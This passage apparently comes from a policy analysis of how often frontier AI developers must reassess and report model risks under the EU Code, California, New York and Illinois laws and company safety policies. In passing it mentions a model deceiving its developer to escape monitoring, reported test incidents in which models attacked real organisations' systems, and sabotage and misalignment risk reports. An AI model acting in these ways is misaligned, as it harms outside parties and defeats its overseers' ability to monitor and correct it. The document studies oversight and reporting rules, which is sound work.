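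Like the ORSA, this combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events, but it also gives examples of what counts as a trigger. The review must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. If a developer plans to give its models much more autonomy in that period, it can't judge its framework only by the models it has already sold.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. The trigger points may be based on time, training compute (the computing power used to train the model), stage of development, number of users, or the tools the model can use. For example, a developer could run hacking tests every month during training and again whenever it gives the model a new tool. Bad results should lead to a deeper assessment.

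These tests come closest to the quarterly and daily figures that banks produce between yearly assessments. They begin before release, so they can catch a dangerous ability while only the developer's staff have access to the model. However, the Code sets no minimum number of tests, so a developer can choose only a few trigger points, which will give it fewer warnings.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do this before placing a model on the market and whenever the conditions for updating the model report are met. It may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, which reduces the work needed for a small change.

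### When a model report needs updating

In each model report, the developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer thus sets some of its own triggers in advance. For example, if it justifies a release partly by saying that no customer can let the model work unattended for more than a day, and later lifts that limit, it can hardly argue that nothing significant has changed. The rule on recalculating an EU insurer's capital requirement works in a similar way.

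A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code doesn't define "materially", but it gives examples:

- one of the conditions named in the report has occurred;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or more computing power while it works;
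- customers use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better testing methods, or other new evidence, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. This distinction makes sense because a developer can delay its own launch but can't control when somebody finds a way round its safeguards.

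A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. To use the last exception, the developer must compare the two models on benchmarks and in its risk scenarios for every risk it has identified.

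A developer that releases models often will rarely have to make this six-monthly update. By 24 May 2026, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was six months old, the company had released two newer Opus models, and it released a third four days later. Even if Opus 4.5 still counted as one of its most capable models, Anthropic could have skipped the update because it was about to release a more capable one. But customers may keep using an older model for months, so this exception is safe only if the developer stops adding tools to that model.

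The developer must give the AI Office access to the first report by the time the model goes on the market, and to any update within five business days of approving the update. It may delay either by up to 15 business days if it promptly provides an interim report and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but needn't include the test results.

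### What counts as a substantial change in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training. Most of its timing rules apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, in which one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

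A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change in risk alone does not trigger this requirement. A developer whose models have become much more dangerous since its last yearly review could wait until the next one to revisit the framework, unless its own policy requires an earlier review.

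For models, the main duty is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also include summaries of the risk assessments they made under their framework, and the results. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless it is mainly for development or testing, so a developer can use a model internally without publishing a report.

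SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" or "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

The law's rule for counting computing power includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier model. Both named examples are forms of training, which suggests that giving an unchanged model new tools would not count as a material modification. But the passage has a different purpose and uses a different term, so it is weak evidence. The law also defines an AI model as a system "that varies in its level of autonomy", which a regulator could cite to support a broader reading.

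A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty makes the framework's test for substantial changes enforceable, but it also discourages the developer from making the test precise. The attorney general can easily show a violation if the framework requires a report for any new tool for controlling a computer, whereas almost any decision complies if the framework only commits the developer to considering all relevant factors.

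California requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports in writing. The rule does not set how often the developer must make such an assessment, although the developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages these risks.

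By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require these recommendations to cover what counts as a substantial modification.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats most of California's timing rules. The codified section, *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same yearly review, 30-day deadline for publishing a modified framework and report for a substantially modified model. Like California's law, it leaves the test for a substantial modification to the developer's framework.

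In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will run the law and may adopt rules to implement it, which could include a test for substantial modification. A developer that wants to report on internal deployment less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

New York has only one duty that combines a fixed schedule with event triggers, and it has little to do with risk. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. That information covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer does not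 have to update its statement when its model becomes twice as good at hacking computers.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definitions and structure closely follow those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably raises the same doubt about substantial modifications. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the law requires a yearly update of the framework and a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. BillTrack50 notes that large developers must also submit periodic summaries on internal use.

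The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as time for developers to build their compliance programmes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. A draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required yearly audits from 2030, so that enough auditors would be available by then, but ZwillGen confirms that the final law does not require them.

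The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The audit can still help with timing, because an auditor looking back over a year can ask which changes the developer made, which it called substantial, and whether it applied its own test consistently. In finance, the yearly assessment limits how long a missed trigger can go unnoticed, and the audit could do the same for AI. The audit's findings will come too late to stop a particular change, but a developer that expects to be audited has a reason to keep records.

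Federal policy could still affect all three laws. The White House has issued an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The order doesn't itself override state law, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which advised companies in January 2026 to assume that the California and New York requirements remained in force. California and New York also let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own, if the responsible state office has approved the federal standard.

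### How quickly developers must report incidents

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines in these rules. Under the EU Code, a developer must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

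California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, which described the bill before it became law. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

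New York's rule also avoids a weakness of the deadline for US bank capital plans, which starts only once the bank itself decides that a change is material. A New York developer's 72 hours start when it determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. It can't gain time by putting off the formal decision, but it may still delay the start by avoiding looking for the facts.

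The state deadlines apply to fewer incidents. Suppose a model on a customer's server breaks into another company's network and destroys data worth $2 million, without injuring anyone. In the EU this is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. In California and New York, the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. To count as a critical safety incident there, the incident would need another feature, such as the model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

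Under the EU Code, an incident can also trigger a new assessment, because it may show that the developer's explanation for accepting the risk was wrong. The California and New York laws require a developer to explain in its framework how it responds to incidents, but don't expressly require it to reassess the model afterwards.

### Before or after the change

Like the EU's insurance rules, the EU Code covers both the assessment and the filing, but it allows five business days rather than the two weeks an insurer has.

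In California and New York, a large AI developer must publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but the law leaves the depth of the underlying assessment to the developer's framework. If the framework allows the company to rely on earlier tests, the report may contain little new information. The US insurance rule is almost the opposite, since it requires a new assessment but no immediate report.

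These AI rules require firms to finish more before a change than most financial rules do. Under the EU Code, a developer must complete any required assessment before releasing a change, whereas a large US bank has 30 days to complete a new capital plan, which can end after the change has happened. The state laws allow a developer to publish the transparency report on release, so outsiders may have no time to read it before customers start using the model.

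None of these rules requires a regulator to approve the assessment before a release. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and can then release the model. The Commission's power to have a model recalled gives the developer a reason to be careful, but a recall cannot undo harm already done or recover a stolen copy. The rules for US banks are stricter in one respect, because banks need approval to make payments to shareholders after a material change.

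| Duty | Calendar | Event | What must be finished beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety framework | Review every 12 months | Earlier review if the framework or compliance with it has materially weakened | Approved framework, two weeks before a model goes on the market |
| EU Code, lighter tests | At dates the developer chooses | At other trigger points it chooses | Depends on the trigger points |
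| EU Code, model report | Update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New model, or a change that materially undermines the last report | Full assessment and report, before a release or a deliberate change on the market |
| California and New York, safety framework | Yearly review | Publication within 30 days of a material modification | Nothing |
| California and New York, model report | None | New or substantially modified model | Report, by the moment of deployment |
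| California and New York, internal deployment | Summary every three months or on another schedule | None | Nothing |
| New York, disclosure statement | Renewal every two years | New owner, or a material change in the reported information | Current statement, before developing, deploying or operating a model |
| Illinois | Yearly framework update; yearly audit from 2028; periodic summaries on internal use | Report on a new or substantially modified model | Report, before deployment |
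| Incident reports | EU updates at least every four weeks | First report within 2 to 15 days in the EU, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours in all three states for imminent danger | Not applicable |

### New tools for an existing model

Larkfield, a hypothetical large frontier developer, has signed the EU Code and sells its models in all three states. It releases a model called Heron on 1 June 2028. On 14 September, Larkfield lets Heron operate users' desktops and raises the maximum time it can run unsupervised from eight hours to five days. Larkfield does not retrain the model or change its name.

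The unchanged name doesn't matter under the EU Code, because the European Commission treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model. The Code also lists additional tools as an example of a reason to update a model report. If the change materially undermines Larkfield's explanation of why Heron's risks were acceptable, Larkfield must complete a full assessment and update the report before 14 September. If Larkfield approves the update on Tuesday 12 September, the AI Office must have access to it by 19 September, five days after customers receive the new features.

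Larkfield could argue that its June assessment already covered the change. This might be true if it had tested Heron with desktop tools over several days and allowed a wide safety margin. The argument would be much harder to defend if the June tests lasted only a few hours, or if the report had named the eight-hour limit as a condition. The Code does not require Larkfield to tell the AI Office that it considered an update and decided against one, so the AI Office might never dispute the decision.

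The six-monthly rule is a second trigger, requiring Larkfield to update the report by 1 December if Heron is still among its most capable models. Larkfield can't use the exception for unchanged models, because it applies only if the model's tools and other features have stayed the same, and under the Code even an immaterial change rules it out. Larkfield could still avoid the update if it planned to release a more capable model before the end of December.

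In California and New York, Larkfield must publish a transparency report by 14 September if its own test for a substantial modification covers new tools or longer runs. If the test covers only further training, Larkfield can release the features without a report. The result is probably the same in Illinois, but an auditor there could later examine whether Larkfield applied its test correctly.

Larkfield might also change its rule on when a report is required before it offers the five-day runs. Suppose its framework requires a report for any run longer than a day, and it deletes that requirement on 1 September. It has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons, so customers could have the five-day runs on 14 September while the public might not learn of the deletion until 1 October. The California and New York laws don't clearly rule this out, because they require a developer to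 comply with its framework but don't specify whether a change takes effect before it is published.

The duties also differ if Larkfield's own engineers start using the longer runs in July, two months before customers do. The EU Code may then require lighter tests, depending on Larkfield's trigger points, and an update within a reasonable time if the change undermines the June report. In California, Larkfield would include a new assessment of the risk in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services only if it had made one.

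Finally, a customer might connect Heron to a tool that Larkfield never offered. New York's law would place no duty on that customer, because companies that only build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Larkfield would probably have no duty under that law either, since it had not modified anything. The EU Code can require Larkfield to reassess Heron after a material change in how customers use it, but only once Larkfield becomes aware of the change.

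## What timing have AI developers set for themselves?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all at first tied new assessments partly to the computing power behind a model, but later dropped that rule. Anthropic has the fullest public record of the three. Since February 2026 it has promised a report on its overall risks every three to six months, and met the first deadline. But Anthropic writes these rules itself, decides when most of the triggers apply, and revised the policy four times in its first five months.

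### Compute as a trigger

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If Larkfield trains its next model with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a new comprehensive assessment when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one. Because the comparison was always with the last model Anthropic had fully assessed, several smaller increases could together trigger an assessment.

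A compute threshold doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is significant, and developers can calculate compute in advance. A company plans a large training run months ahead, so it knows roughly when it will cross the threshold and can have its testers ready.

Unlike a calendar deadline, the trigger also comes sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a developer reaches a fourfold increase in about seven and a half months. If the rate of progress doubled, to 81-fold growth in a year, the developer would reach it in less than four months.

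Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do because it is only one source of ability. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can add a lot of ability with little computing power. New tools can add ability without any training. A model can also do better by working longer on each answer, which uses computing power at run time but does not add to the training total. When Larkfield let Heron operate desktops for up to five days, Heron's effective compute stayed the same. Training compute became a poorer guide when reasoning models arrived, since they depend heavily on fine-tuning and run-time computation.

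Anthropic partly allowed for this with a second trigger in version 2.2, which applied once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The executive responsible for the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If neither trigger applied and the executive did not order an assessment, the policy required no further testing.

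### From three months to six

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set the interval for fine-tuning improvements at three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024, after completing its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to get better results from the model, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also found that a three-month cycle made teams focus on running frequent evaluations instead of improving their methods.

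The three-day delay is trivial, and the explanation is plausible. A hurried test can miss things a model can do and so give false reassurance. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic could have kept the three-month deadline for a lighter set of tests and allowed six months for a full assessment, much as banks update some figures between yearly assessments. Its new policy promised routine preliminary tests but set no fixed interval for them.

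### A report on the whole company

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaces both old triggers with a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally. It describes the safeguards, rates the remaining risk for each kind of threat and for the company overall, and explains why Anthropic considers the benefits worth that risk. It must also describe how the safeguards have changed since the previous report. A Risk Report is closer to an ORSA than a system card is, because it assesses the company and not just one product.

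Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as first published in February, required each report to cover every model publicly available when the report came out. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lets the report cover the models available on a "coverage date" that Anthropic chooses, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic thought that not having to add recent changes at short notice would make it easier to write a thorough report that stays useful for several months.

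The change affected the next report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published it on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. Anthropic released Opus 5 between those dates, on 24 July. The report would have had to cover Opus 5 under the February wording, but not under the July wording.

If the next report comes after the full six months, the information in the August report will be seven months old by then. The information in Northgate Mutual's ORSA got to be 23 months old. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that even the one-month gap before publication now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

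### New models between reports

If Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at the same time. This analysis can be a section of the system card, and Anthropic does not have to publish a new Risk Report for each model.

In February, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it was comparing a new model with every model whose relevant risks it had analysed publicly, including in a system card. Each system card therefore raises the baseline, and a series of small improvements may never count as significant, like Northgate's purchases of small insurers. This is less worrying because Anthropic must publish some analysis each time the baseline rises, but a system card is a weaker basis than a Risk Report, which Anthropic says it holds to a higher standard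 of thoroughness.

For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose risks from misalignment (harmful behaviour its developer did not intend) or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. The company's own conclusion starts the 30 days, as under the capital plan rule for large US banks. If Anthropic started using such a model on 1 March and reached its conclusion on 20 March, it could publish as late as 19 April, after seven weeks of use.

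The Risk Reports do give outsiders information they would otherwise lack about internal models. The August report disclosed a model, called only Model 2, that Anthropic planned to keep for its own use. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, the strongest model in the company's range at the time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, said in early 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions about such models in a structured way.

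### When outsiders review the report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

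Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should request one next time.

A required review would probably come too late to influence the decision it examines. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to its board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

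METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, although the policy did not require an external review. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review had some effect. But the review appeared on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report and three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and it dealt with Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

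### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Version 3's largest change was to what happens after a bad assessment. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. It now recommends many of the stronger safeguards to the whole industry, without promising to adopt them alone. Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

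Another reason, which Williams and Freund mention, is that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to admit that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because admitting it could oblige the company to add very costly safeguards or stop work. Large US banks have a similar reason to put off declaring a material change. Anthropic may have made its assessments more honest by reducing what an admission obliges it to do, but the assessments also constrain it less, since it can now report that a risk is high and carry on.

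Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that being open about constraints was better than retaining a promise Anthropic would not honour. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public report. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had based important decisions.

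Anthropic has also kept rewording the threshold for automated research. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and added in July that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold has proved difficult to put into practice, which is believable, but the July change took effect a week before the coverage date of the August report. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was trying to avoid a result, but outsiders can hardly rule it out when a company can reword its own trigger just before applying it. Discussing the August report, thezvi argued that companies should face a much higher bar for changing a rule when an event is about to test it.

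ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This did not by itself mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because faster development is not the same as a doubled rate of progress in what AI can do. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, promised a report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

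On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The article is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, the rule on external review could apply to the next Risk Report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

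OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the compute thresholds would have meant testing about every four months at OpenAI, every seven and a half at Anthropic, and nearly every ten at Google DeepMind. These differences suggest that nobody knew how large an increase in compute makes a model significantly more dangerous.

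Both companies later dropped these figures. OpenAI's April 2025 version listed events instead. It covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, and AI agents that substantially advanced the frontier, including important ones for internal use. It also covered updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes, such as significant new features, that made an earlier report inapplicable. That last trigger would probably have covered Heron's new tools, which a compute rule would not have, but OpenAI decides when a report no longer applies.

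In its 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind committed to evaluating its most powerful models "regularly" and to evaluating any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. It gave no interval, so an outsider can't tell when a regular evaluation is overdue.

### Deadlines kept and missed

Anthropic had published two similar reports before it promised a regular series. The first, Anthropic (2025), was a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic then promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published the second, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

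The exact publication date of the first Risk Report is less certain. Anthropic dates it February 2026 and describes it as the first under version 3, which took effect on 24 February. The table is therefore based on the assumption that it was published between 24 and 28 February. The August report is the second, according to ai.rud.is (2026).

| Report | As-of date | Finished or published | Days since the previous report |
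|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 | 20 August 2025 | 26 October 2025 | – |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | – | 10 February 2026 | 107 |
| First Risk Report | – | 24–28 February 2026 | 14–18 |
| Second Risk Report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 167–171 |
| Third Risk Report | At most 30 days before publication | Due by 14 February 2027 | At most 184 |

Only one complete interval has therefore passed under the policy, and it lasted about five and a half months. Anthropic kept its promise but used most of the time allowed. It shortened the delay between the as-of date and finishing the document from 67 days for the pilot to 30 days for the August report.

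Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company also met a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early, on 6 October 2026. The goal was to build a system that finds ways round its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as outside testers do. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal.

Developers have sometimes published a model's safety documents after releasing it, or not at all. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its model card on 16 April, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic had set no deadline for its report, and Google and OpenAI could each cite a distinction in their own terms. But Google's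 customers could use the experimental version for three weeks before the card appeared. A company that can decide whether a release counts as experimental or frontier can also decide whether its duty to report has begun.

A report can also be on time and still miss something important. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations' systems. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the coverage date of Anthropic's August report. The April incident fell within the period of that report, but the policy does not guarantee that a report fully covers what the company learns after the coverage date. More frequent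 reports would not have helped while nobody was checking the records.

But regular reporting revealed problems that a rule triggered by new models might have missed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over 11 months while the filters against biological weapons were off. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. According to thezvi, Anthropic's detailed arguments supported a "very low" risk from misalignment, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

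### Who can demand an earlier assessment

No regulator enforces Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with laws such as California's in a separate compliance framework, so a late Risk Report would probably not incur California's penalty for breaking a framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including its support for the California law and its delay of Mythos.

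These policies also give no outside supervisor the power to demand an assessment before it is due, a power the Federal Reserve used with the large US banks in 2020. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of a Risk Report but cannot order a new report. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not check whether its conclusions are still right.

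The incidents of July 2026 were an obvious occasion for such a demand. A supervisor could have ordered every frontier developer to check its test records as soon as OpenAI disclosed its failure. Anthropic voluntarily checked its own within two days, but other developers' safety policies did not require them to do the same. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has since called for a law that would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment and let regulators block either one. Without such a law, Anthropic can wait until 14 February 2027 to publish its next Risk Report, unless it decides that something calls for an earlier one.

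## Can a yearly assessment keep up with frontier AI?

A yearly assessment is frequent enough for the parts of a frontier developer that change slowly, such as who is responsible for each risk. It is too infrequent for judging what the company's best model can do or whether its safeguards still work. If a measure of capability doubles every four months, the figure in a yearly report can be too low by a factor of 13 by the time the next report appears. A good forecast could partly correct for this, but forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress.

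### How old an assessment gets

An assessment is L months old when it is published, where L is the lag between its as-of date and publication. If a new assessment comes out every T months, the old one is L + T months old just before it is replaced, and its average age while in use is L + T/2 months. A yearly assessment published three months after its as-of date is therefore between 3 and 15 months old while it is in use, and 9 months old on average.

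Engineers use the same arithmetic for sensors that send readings to a distant monitor. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for average age, which reduces to L + T/2 if the interval T and the lag L never vary. Irregular intervals raise the average age because more of the time falls within the long gaps. If reports come alternately 6 and 18 months apart, the average gap is still 12 months, but the average age rises from 9 to 10½ months.

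A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(a/d) in *a* months. The table applies this formula to doubling times of four months, which is near the middle of the estimates for METR's time horizon, and seven months, which is near the slow end.

| Interval and lag | Youngest, average and oldest age | Growth by then, doubling every 4 months | Growth by then, doubling every 7 months |
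|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, lag of 3 | 3, 9 and 15 months | 1.7, 4.8 and 13 times | 1.3, 2.4 and 4.4 times |
| 12 months, lag of 11 (Northgate's dates) | 11, 17 and 23 months | 6.7, 19 and 54 times | 3.0, 5.4 and 9.8 times |
| 6 months, lag of 1 (the longest Anthropic's policy allows) | 1, 4 and 7 months | 1.2, 2.0 and 3.4 times | 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0 times |
| 3 months, lag of 1 | 1, 2½ and 4 months | 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 times | 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 times |

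Shortening the lag between the as-of date and publication by a month makes the newest report a month fresher at all times, while shortening the interval between reports by a month lowers the average age by only half a month. But people also use the lag to check the work. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes a Federal Reserve proposal to move the as-of date of its stress tests from 31 December back to 30 September, as part of changes that would let the public comment on the scenarios. Banks may find three more months of lag a fair exchange for that, but if a quantity doubles every four months, the extra lag would make every figure wrong by a further factor of 1.7.

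The time-horizon factors in the table show how far the description of the model has fallen behind, not how much the risk has grown. A model that can complete tasks 13 times as long isn't 13 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because the risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and whether the new ability helps anyone do harm. The ability to complete longer software tasks may add almost nothing to the risk from biological weapons, while the risk of a cyberattack could rise more than 13-fold if an attack that nearly always failed now usually succeeds.

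A reader who knows the trend can also correct for it, much as one adjusts an old price for inflation, but the correction becomes less reliable as the assessment ages. After 4 months, the two doubling times give fairly close results, with growth by factors of 1.5 and 2. After 15 months the factors are 4.4 and 13, so a reader who doesn't know which doubling time is right can be wrong by a factor of three.

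### Can an assessment cover models that don't exist yet?

The best defence of the yearly cycle is that an ORSA looks ahead. It covers the business plan, so Northgate's can account for policies the company hasn't sold yet. Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, could similarly use its January assessment to decide which safeguards it would need for each model it expects to release before the next assessment. If the models turned out as expected, the assessment could still be useful in December, even though its test results were old.

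However, finance often looks ahead in a more limited sense. Tarullo (2024), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, explains that a bank stress test projects how a bad scenario would affect the assets on the bank's balance sheet. In a test of a hypothetical recession, for example, the bank already holds the mortgages and has records of how similar ones performed. Larkfield could similarly ask what would happen if far more attackers tried to misuse a model it already sells. Predicting how a model it hasn't trained will behave is much harder.

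Larkfield would have to forecast both how capable its models will be and how well its safeguards will work on them. Forecasters have at least some track record of predicting capability. Larkfield can build a stronger filter early, but it can't test the filter against a model that doesn't exist yet, and it can't infer from a benchmark trend whether that model will try to evade monitoring.

### How good are the forecasts?

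Some forecasts of capability have been far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, so an assessment based on the median forecast would have been out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

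That example is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. But the miss was not isolated. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

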